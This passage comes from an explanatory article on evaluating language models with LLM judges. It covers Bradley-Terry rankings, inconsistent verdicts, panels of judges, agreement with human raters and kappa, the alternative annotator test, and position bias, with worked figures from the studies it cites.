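A leaderboard has to turn pairwise choices into a ranking of whole systems. The simplest way is to calculate each system's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, usually with a tie as half a win. Suppose three systems answer the same 60 questions and the judge compares every pair of answers, with no ties:

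| | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Win rate | Bradley-Terry strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 36 of 60 | 45 of 60 | 67.5% | 3 |
| Y | 24 of 60 | – | 40 of 60 | 53.3% | 2 |
| Z | 15 of 60 | 20 of 60 | – | 29.2% | 1 |

The last column comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each system *i* a positive strength *q*ᵢ and assumes that

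$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{q_i}{q_i + q_j}$$

A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Only their ratios matter, so Z's strength can be set to 1. The fit here is exact. With strengths of 3 and 2, X should beat Y in 3/(3 + 2) = 60% of comparisons, and it did.

Bradley-Terry has an advantage over win rates when systems face different opponents. Suppose a new system, W, is compared only with Z and wins 42 of 60 comparisons. Its 70% win rate ranks it above X, but Z is the weakest system, and X beat Z 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives W a strength of 2.33, which ranks it between Y and X.

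Leaderboards often convert these strengths to Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. X would be about 191 points ahead of Z.

### When verdicts contradict each other

A ranking of this kind assumes that the choices are consistent. But a judge's scores can conflict with its direct choices, and it can prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. If three systems form such a cycle, each beating the next 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model can only give them equal strengths, which hides the cycle.

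Yidong Wang and colleagues measured both problems on answers to 580 questions from two chatbot benchmarks, comparing a standard procedure with one called TrustJudge. The standard procedure gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5. When it compares two answers, it counts a tie if the verdict changes with the order in which they are shown. TrustJudge uses weighted scores on a 100-point scale and adds up the probabilities from both orders. Each table cell shows the standard procedure's result first and TrustJudge's second.

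| Judge | Pairs where scores and choice conflict | Sets of four responses with contradictory choices | Sets of five responses with contradictory choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

The 28% figure for GPT-4o includes pairs in which the two responses had equal scores but the direct comparison produced a winner, and pairs in which the scores differed but the comparison was a tie, so GPT-4o reversed its preference in fewer than 28% of pairs. The researchers attribute most of the inconsistency to the five-point scale, which forces responses of different quality into the same score. The two procedures also give the judge different information, since a fault may be easier to notice beside a response that lacks it.

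The figures for contradictory choices also need careful interpretation. A set of five responses contains ten groups of three, and a contradiction in any one group counts against the whole set. Most of the contradictions involved ties rather than circular preferences. The judge found A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. This isn't necessarily irrational. If three cups of tea each have slightly more sugar than the last, someone may be unable to taste the difference between neighbouring cups but still tell the first from the third.

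TrustJudge reduces such contradictions partly by declaring fewer ties. Its choices also matched the human-checked labels in 81.5% of pairs, compared with 78.7% for GPT-4o. However, this measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the label names a winner, so part of the gain may come simply from declaring fewer ties.

Contradictions seem to be more common when the candidates are close in quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from groups of three systems. Its choices contradicted each other on 4% of questions when the systems differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the rate was 21 to 23% in every group.

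When Xu and colleagues averaged the results over all the questions and showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders, they found no circles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) among 20 systems. But the sizes of the wins were still inconsistent with one another. This can affect rankings on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, which saves money by comparing every system with a single baseline. Changing the baseline from Llama-3-70B to Claude 3 Opus changed the ranking.

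The researchers therefore recommend comparing every pair of systems in a round-robin tournament and calculating Bradley-Terry strengths from the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.950 to 0.964. Adding a system to a leaderboard of 20 would then take 19 sets of comparisons instead of one. They reduced this to about five by choosing each opponent based on the results so far, and the ranking stayed nearly the same.

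### Reasons before or after the verdict

The order of the reply's parts matters because, in the formula for its probability, each token depends only on the tokens before it. The judge's written reasons can therefore affect its score only if it writes them first, so that they are part of the text from which it calculates the score.

Whether a judge writes its reasons or its score first can have a large effect on the score. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, asked four OpenAI models to rate faults in 25 sets of dialogues, from 1 for no problems to 10 for severe ones. One version of GPT-4 gave an average of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. A later version of GPT-4 showed almost no difference (7.54 and 7.69). The researchers did not collect human ratings, so their experiment doesn't show which order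 is more accurate.

A prompt can easily put the score before the reasoning that is meant to support it. *BoRP* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the judge to formulate a rationale and then assign a score "based on that rationale". But the required output is a single line with the score first, so the written rationale cannot have influenced the score. The exception is a reasoning model, which writes out a line of thought before its visible reply. It may reach its verdict there, in which case the order of the visible reply matters less.

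Writing reasons first also affects the weighted score. Victor Wang and colleagues found that it made the probabilities more concentrated on one score. For GPT-4o's pointwise scores, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once a judge has written that a response contains a serious error, a low score is almost certain. Much of the uncertainty is then about which reasons the judge will write, and the score probabilities at the end of a single reply do not capture it. The evidence is mixed on whether writing reasons first improves accuracy.

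### Combining several verdicts

Having the judge write several complete replies and averaging their scores can capture that uncertainty. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared this with a single score from greedy decoding. In one setting, averaging raised the correlation with human scores from 0.635 to 0.666. It also did better than taking the median or the most common score. But repeated sampling cannot remove an error the model makes every time.

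A panel of different models might judge better than a single model if its members make different errors. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) combined three small models from different companies. The panel decided by majority vote whether an answer was correct. It averaged scores from 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no majority on that scale. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4 and agreed better with human labels on three sets of factual questions. On one set, Cohen's kappa was 0.76 for the panel and 0.63 for GPT-4. But much of this gain came from the choice of models, since one panel member, Claude 3 Haiku, reached 0.75 by itself and beat the panel on another set.

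Researchers now use panels in practice. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 scores for AI diagnoses of 300 patients, more than its medical experts could provide. Three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored every diagnosis independently, and the researchers averaged their scores. The panel generally agreed with the experts but was consistently stricter, so the researchers calibrated it on 300 expert scores.

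More judges help less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. He estimated the number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

where $\bar{\varphi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences the best member was well ahead, with 84.2% against 77.7%.

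*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Chao Li, Yingying Yu and Yunfeng Li, 2026) extended the test to 32 judges and again found that they were worth only about two votes by this measure. The most accurate individual judges also did not make the best panel. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

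Other researchers give some judges more weight than others, depending on the response. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Xiaochuan Li, Ke Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict which judges would agree with human experts, based on features such as a text's length and complexity. It then picks a panel for each text and weights the members' scores by their predicted reliability. In two tests of panel size, performance peaked at about five to eight judges and then declined slightly. In *JudgeMoE*, Yiqi Liu, Joseph James and colleagues (2026) combine the judges' full probability distributions instead of their final scores, also with different weights for each example. Their method beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 tests, with an average gain of 0.04 in rank correlation.

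## How closely do verdicts match human judgement?

The best-known evidence that LLM judges match people is a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters over 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The meaning of such a figure depends a good deal on how researchers handle ties, how hard the comparisons are and whose opinions they collect.

### The MT-Bench experiment

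Zheng and colleagues counted their 58 raters, mostly graduate students, as experts. Each rater compared chatbots' answers to at least 20 of MT-Bench's 80 two-part questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers in both orders. The researchers defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater gave the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

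One measure of agreement between GPT-4 and human judges includes ties, and counts pairs on which GPT-4's two verdicts conflicted as ties. The other includes only comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the human judges consistently named a winner.

| | Ties kept | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4 and a person, first answers | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, first answers | 63% | 81% |
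| GPT-4 and a person, follow-up answers | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, follow-up answers | 67% | 82% |

The well-known figure of over 80% comes from the right-hand column, which excludes ties. With ties included, GPT-4 and a person gave the same verdict about two-thirds of the time. Agreement between people falls by a similar amount, so under either count GPT-4 agrees with a person about as often as two people agree with each other.

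Leaving out ties removed 36% of the comparisons on the first answers, including every one in which GPT-4 gave contradictory verdicts. Excluding ties can make a weak judge look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues also tested judges on 3,000 votes from users of Chatbot Arena. With ties kept, GPT-3.5 agreed with the users 54% of the time, ten points behind GPT-4. Without ties, it agreed 83% of the time, four points behind, but this covers only half of its comparisons.

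Agreement also rose with the gap in strength between the two chatbots, from about 70% when they were similar to nearly 100% when they were very unequal (ties were left out, so guessing would give 50%). The six chatbots ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4 itself, so the average includes many easy comparisons. A developer choosing between two versions of the same product would probably see agreement closer to 70%.

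GPT-4's 85% agreement with people is slightly higher than the 81% between two people, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better judge than a person. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular answer 80% of the time. Two people then agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, while a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a random person in 80%. The result suggests that GPT-4's choices were close to the majority's, which is useful if the developer wants to know what most people prefer.

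When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have pointed out things they had missed, or its confident writing may have swayed them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the raters saw no equally fluent argument for the other side.

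### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa puts raw agreement in proportion to what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

To find $p_e$, one assumes that each rater keeps the same overall share of each label but hands the labels out at random. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 100 responses as pass or fail, and they agree on 80. Here are two ways this could happen:

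| | Both pass | Only the judge passes | Only the person passes | Both fail | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the responses are good | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Most responses are good | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the first case both raters pass half the responses, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. In the second they each pass 90, which raises chance agreement to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and makes kappa slightly negative. That seems fair, because the judge passed all ten responses that the person failed.

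GPT-4's 66% agreement with people on the first answers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49, and the 63% agreement between two people to about 0.45, using the chance levels that Zheng and colleagues give. Excluding ties raises the kappas to 0.70 and 0.62. So the kappa for the same votes can look middling or good, depending on how ties are treated.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues carried out what they describe as the largest evaluation of LLM judges so far. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 models from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of answers, labelled with people's preferences between them. JudgeBench has 350 pairs from fields such as mathematics and coding, labelled by which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred response and a rejected one.

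The table gives the kappas of seven of the 21 judges, with their ranks in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
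| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 0.679 (19) |

All 21 judges score between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, but their scores on JudgeBench range from 0.271 to 0.875, so the best judges there almost always pick the correct answer while the worst do only moderately better than guessing. A judge can therefore match people's preferences and still be poor at spotting errors. GPT-4, for example, called the faulty answer about the Federal Reserve accurate.

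Rankings varied widely between benchmarks. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by four places or more. Llama 3.3 70B moved furthest, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues give this shift as 14 places in their abstract and 15 in their results section; 15 is consistent with the kappas. They also name Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the only judges in the top three on every benchmark, but by their own figures Opus was fourth on RewardBench.

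Part of this movement is noise. A rough calculation puts the margin of error for each kappa on MT-Bench at about 0.03 in either direction, and the judges ranked 5th and 17th are only 0.035 apart, so Llama's fifth place may mean little. Chance is less likely to explain its poor result on JudgeBench. The margin of error there is larger, about 0.1, because the benchmark is smaller, but Llama is 0.3 behind the judges in the middle of the table.

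Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it, to keep conditions similar across judges. Those models might do better on JudgeBench with reasoning switched on, since checking a sum or a program usually requires reasoning.

The study also tested whether judges gave the same verdict when they saw the same pair again. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most consistent, scoring 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 means perfect repetition. But its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.289, the third lowest. It was consistent partly because it kept favouring the response in one position, so a high repeat score is not evidence that a judge is right.

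### Where does the gap come from?

Raw agreement on MT-Bench was far higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, a difference of 34 percentage points. The average difference across judges was 39 points. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad ones.

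The arithmetic does not support that explanation. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.849 - 0.511}{1 - 0.511} \approx 0.69$$

Chance agreement of 69% is implausibly high. Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench's labels as evenly spread over A, B and tie, which would put chance agreement at about 33%. Even with only two equally common labels, it would be 50%. At their own figure of 33%, a raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77.

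The likely reason is that the two figures cover different sets of answers. In calculating raw agreement, Norman and colleagues leave out the pairs that people called a tie. They never mention doing this for kappa, and their discussion of it assumes three labels. If kappa does include ties, then a kappa of 0.511 with chance at 33% corresponds to a raw agreement of

$$0.511 \times (1 - 0.333) + 0.333 \approx 0.67$$

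This is almost the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 when they kept ties.

On this reading, chance explains less than half of the gap. Without ties, and with chance agreement at 50%, Gemini's 0.849 becomes a kappa of 0.70, a drop of 15 points. The other 19 points come from including ties, because judges and people agree much less often on tied pairs. RewardBench has no ties among its labels, and its gap between raw agreement and kappa is about what chance would produce. Gemini's raw agreement of 0.956 should give a kappa of 0.91, and the reported value is 0.898.

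Gemini's figures on JudgeBench (raw agreement of 0.964 and a kappa of 0.841) are more puzzling, because they imply chance agreement of 77% even though each pair has one correct answer. Perhaps the raw figure also omits pairs that the judge called a tie. The kappas are probably safer to compare, since they appear to cover every pair.

Norman and colleagues are right that a raw agreement of 85% needs context, but so does a kappa of 0.5. Two people in the 2023 experiment had a kappa of about 0.45 on the first answers and 0.50 on the follow-ups, so a judge with 0.51 agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Any judge would find it hard to do much better against labels on which people differ so often.

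This would also explain why MT-Bench scores have barely improved. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2024 and March 2026, scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on it, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. Newer models have become much better at recognising correct answers, but little of that improvement can show up on MT-Bench because the human opinions it uses are divided.

### Which humans?

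Studies of LLM judges usually average several people's ratings and treat the result as the human view. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested what happens when different groups of people rate the same texts. SummEval, the collection of news summaries used to test ROUGE, is suitable for this because it contains separate ratings from experts and crowdworkers. Its 1,600 summaries came from 16 systems that each summarised the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers each scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

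Narayanan had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model score all the summaries and compared its scores with each group's average. The table shows the correlations.

| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
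| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same scores could support a claim that the judge matches people moderately well, if the people are the experts, or not at all, if they are the crowdworkers. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Across six versions of the model, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053.

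It would be natural to assume that the crowdworkers were careless, but careless people do not agree with each other, and these did. The usual check is reliability, which estimates how closely a group's average would match the average of another group of the same size and kind. If $R_1$ is the correlation between two single raters, then the reliability of an average of *k* raters is

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

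For coherence, $R_1$ was 0.559 among the experts and 0.493 among the crowdworkers. These values give a reliability of 0.79 for the three experts and 0.83 for the five crowdworkers, so both groups pass the check.

Reliability can't show which group is right, because it compares raters only with others in their own group. Five people who all misread "fluency" as "how easy the story is to follow" may agree closely with each other without measuring fluency. The two reliability figures do rule out random error as the cause of the mismatch. If both groups had been measuring the same quality, errors of this size would still have allowed a correlation of up to √(0.79 × 0.83) ≈ 0.81 between their averages. The actual correlation for coherence was 0.04, so the groups must have been responding to different things.

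Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on which system had written the summary. For the experts it was 18% to 34% across the criteria. For the crowdworkers it was about 1%, no more than chance would produce. But 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores depended on the article, against about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers seem to have reacted to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, perhaps the story itself.

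Ratings that don't distinguish between summarisation systems can't rank them, which is a good reason to prefer the experts' ratings for that purpose. But distinguishing between systems doesn't prove that the experts were right about coherence or fluency, since a group that simply rewarded long summaries would do the same.

The two groups also followed different procedures. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores during the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and independently. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.41 in the first round, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, but rose to 0.71 in the second. The second round may have corrected mistakes, or it may just have brought the experts' scores closer together. Finding out would require evidence other than the ratings, such as whether people who read the highly rated summaries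 can answer more questions about the articles.

No one knows how common such splits are. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to test judges and found that only SummEval had everything needed for this comparison of individual texts; several of the others don't identify separate groups of raters. The split is probably not universal. In the 2023 experiment, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the graduate students 85% of the time and with anonymous Chatbot Arena users 87% of the time. The two groups judged different conversations, so this is only weak evidence that experts and ordinary users want similar things from a chatbot, even if they rate news summaries differently.

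### When can a judge replace a person?

Neither raw agreement nor kappa has a set threshold at which a judge counts as good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a yes-or-no test. It compares the judge with each person in turn and checks which of the two is closer to the other people, so the judge doesn't have to match people perfectly to pass.

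The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 texts, and works as follows:

1. The people and the judge label the same texts.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each text, the researcher measures how well the judge matches the remaining people, and how well the person set aside matches them. With labels, the measure is the share of matches. With scores, it is based on the distance between them.
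3. The researcher calculates the share of texts on which the judge did at least as well as the person, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge, $\rho^h$. A draw counts towards both.
4. The judge wins against this person if a statistical test shows that $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance ε lets a judge win even if it is slightly worse, because it is cheaper.
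5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. If the judge wins against at least half of them, it passes.

Suppose three people label a response "good", "good" and "bad", and the judge labels it "good". If the researcher sets aside the third person, the judge matches both remaining labels and the third person matches neither, so the judge does better. If the researcher sets aside the first person instead, the remaining labels are "good" and "bad", and the judge and the first person each match one, so they tie.

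Now suppose that over 100 texts the judge does better than a given person on 15, worse on 20, and draws on 65. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho^h$ is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2 the judge wins, because a result this good would occur less than 1% of the time if its true disadvantage were as large as 0.2. With an allowance of 0.1 it doesn't win, because a result this good would occur about 20% of the time if its true disadvantage were 0.1.

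The choice of ε therefore matters a great deal. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers, on the grounds that experts cost more. This makes sense for budgeting, but it gives a judge the most leeway in fields where people hire experts because mistakes are serious. The test also doesn't measure whether the people are right. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could make a judge look good by comparing it with weak raters, and advise researchers to report how well the raters agreed.

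They tried the test with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on each of eight datasets. None passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, where they used the experts' ratings. Those two are among the datasets researchers most often use to test judges. With four worked examples in the prompt, two models passed on SummEval, but nothing they tried got any model to pass on MT-Bench.

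The MT-Bench result looks surprising given the 2023 experiment. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o did at least as well as the person set aside in 77% of comparisons. But there were only about two human votes per pair of answers, so setting one person aside often left just one other vote to compare with. People also disagreed on about a third of the pairs. With labels this noisy, a judge that is good enough can easily fail the test. Failing means that nobody has yet justified replacing people with the judge, but it doesn't show that the judge is worse than a person.

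Results also varied within a single task. When the models assessed photographs of skin lesions, they all passed for colour features, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When they assessed chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers, they all passed for sensitivity and all failed for four of the other nine criteria. A judge that passes overall may therefore still be unfit to replace people on some criteria.

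The original test works best when the same people label every text, which large projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a version that doesn't need this. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts with a few human labels for each, then replaces one human label per text with the model's. The model passes if agreement within these mixed groups is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human ones. About 100 texts are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended most on the task.

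### A judge of German law exams

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test of Calderon and colleagues to an LLM judge in German law, where human exam marking is notoriously uneven. Students write a full solution to a case and earn marks for how they connect the law to the facts as well as for the result. In an earlier German study, 23 markers graded the same 15 exams, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

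The main judge was GPT-5.4-mini. It received the case, a reference solution and a rubric with ten criteria, and scored each answer out of 100. To check its scoring, the researchers took three answers to each of 15 cases: one from a person working without AI, one from a person who could use AI, and one from an LLM alone. Three people from a group of five marked each of the 45 answers without knowing who or what had written it. Their highest and lowest scores for the same answer differed by 24 points on average.

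The first two kinds of answer counted as human-written, although half of them were written with access to AI.

| | Human-written (30) | LLM-written (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Average distance from the average human score | 10.8 points | 13.1 points |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of comparisons in which the judge did at least as well as the person set aside | 62% | 41% |
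| Human markers the judge won against | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Result of the test (ε = 0.15) | Pass | Fail |

Taken at face value, these results suggest that GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human marker for answers by people but not for answers by other models. This is a problem because LLM judges mostly assess text written by LLMs, and Nagl and colleagues used this judge to rank 12 of them. A judge that passes a test on one kind of text may fail it on another, even when the cases, the rubric and the markers are the same.

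But the samples were very small. Each marker had scored between 14 and 21 of the human-written answers and, on average, only nine of the LLM-written ones. The recommended number is 50 to 100. Nagl and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for the share of markers beaten on human-written answers at 15% to 95%, and they describe the pass as a promising direction rather than an established result. The failure on LLM-written answers is uncertain too, because a judge has to do extremely well to beat a marker in a statistical test with nine answers. Still, the lack of data probably doesn't fully explain the failure, since every measure in the table was worse for the LLM-written answers, and a figure of 41% would fall short of the allowance even in a larger sample.

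The researchers repeated the test with five other judges. On the human-written answers, Claude Opus 4.7 also won against three of the five markers and passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each won against two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro against one and Qwen3.5-397B against none.

Some of these judges scored answers written by other models much higher than the human markers did. Gemini's scores averaged 18 points above the markers' for LLM-written answers and 7 points above for human-written ones. For Qwen, the gaps were 17 and 9 points. GPT-5.4-mini's average was within half a point of the markers' for both kinds of answer, so its errors on individual answers largely cancelled out.

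This generosity had little effect on the ranking of the 12 systems. GPT-5.4-mini's ranking had a rank correlation of between 0.92 and 0.97 with those of the other five judges. But the generosity had a large effect on how many answers passed. With the pass mark at 50 points, GPT-5.4-mini passed 62% of the systems' answers and Qwen passed 88%. When the researchers lowered each judge's scores by the average amount they exceeded the human markers' scores, Qwen's pass rate fell to 58%, but Gemini's fell from 74% to 46%, well below GPT-5.4-mini's. Even a judge that ranks systems reliably may therefore need a check against human marks before anyone uses it to decide whether a particular answer is good enough.

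## Which mistakes do judges make, and what reduces them?

LLM judges make two kinds of mistakes. Something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses or a few lines of padding, can change their verdict, and they can miss something that should have changed it, such as a false statement.

Researchers usually test whether an irrelevant feature affects a judge's verdict by altering the feature and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated this approach. A judge compares two responses. Another model then rewrites one of them, for example by lengthening it without adding information or by inserting an invented book citation, and the judge compares them again. If the verdict changes and the rewrite didn't affect the response's quality, the judge is biased. Quality is easy to hold constant when only the order of the responses changes,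 harder when length changes, and hardest when authorship changes, because it is difficult to make one model's text look like another's without making it better or worse.

### Position

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested position bias on answers that were deliberately hard to tell apart. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders.

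| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The judges showed position bias even though the prompt told them to avoid it. Claude-v1 also seemed biased towards the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, it favoured the first answer only 11% of the time and the second 29%. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but it made each judgement four times as expensive, and the researchers warned that greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy.

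Norman and colleagues measured position bias in 21 newer judges on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge with no preference for either position should pick the response in first place half the time. Their measure is the distance from one half:

$$\text{position bias} = |P(\text{first response wins}) - 0.5|$$

It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse than Pro, scoring 0.125, even though the two models belong to the same family.

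Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge. A judge can be both repeatable and position-biased because running the same prompt again only tests whether the same input gives the same output, while position bias shows up only when the order of the responses changes. For example, a judge that always picks the first response will pick X every time it is shown X and then Y, and Y every time it is shown Y and then X. Its verdicts are perfectly repeatable but worthless. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder form of the same combination, with a repeatability of 0.988 out of 1.

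A low average bias can also hide frequent changes of verdict. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, but it changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs when the order changed, almost as often as Qwen 3 8B (18.9%). It favoured the first response in some pairs and the second in others, and these preferences cancelled out in the average. The changes do little harm to a ranking based on thousands of comparisons, but they matter to anyone who relies on a single verdict. Some of them were probably random, because MiniMax was the least repeatable of the judges tested.

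The exact sizes of these biases are uncertain, because the two measures don't fit together. If a judge changes its verdict on a share *f* of pairs, always in favour of the first response, and never declares a tie, then the first response wins in

$$\frac{1-f}{2} + f = 0.5 + \frac{f}{2}$$

of the comparisons. The bias can't exceed *f*/2, which for Qwen 3 8B is about 0.095, half the published figure. Norman and colleagues measured the two quantities in separate runs, and ties may have affected them differently. It is also possible that the published bias is twice what the formula gives.

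Judges seem to fall back on position when they can't tell which response is better. Among the 17 judges Norman and colleagues tested for this, the average share of changed verdicts rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, changed only about 2% of their verdicts there, a smaller share than on MT-Bench.

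Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a similar pattern on LLMBar, a benchmark of pairs designed to mislead judges. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change fewer verdicts when the order of the pair was reversed (correlation −0.957). But MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Choosing a better model therefore reduces position bias, but a second run in the opposite order is still needed.

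Swapping the order of two answers can expose a judge's preference for a position, but not an unfounded preference for one of the texts. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same items on a checklist, so the judge had no stated reason to prefer either. Llama-3.1-8B picked the same position in both orders for 58 of the 60 pairs. Qwen2.5-14B did so for 32 pairs, but picked the same text both times for another 27. Swapping would turn the 32 into ties and leave the 27 as apparently sound verdicts. Some of those 27 might be defensible, since a checklist doesn't capture everything that makes one answer better than another.

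A stricter prompt can suppress unwarranted preferences, but it can also make the judge miss real differences. With Qwen2.5-32B, it cut the rate of unwarranted preferences from 26% to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the judge identified the better answer only 50% of the time, down from 94%, because it now called many of those pairs ties.

### Length and formatting

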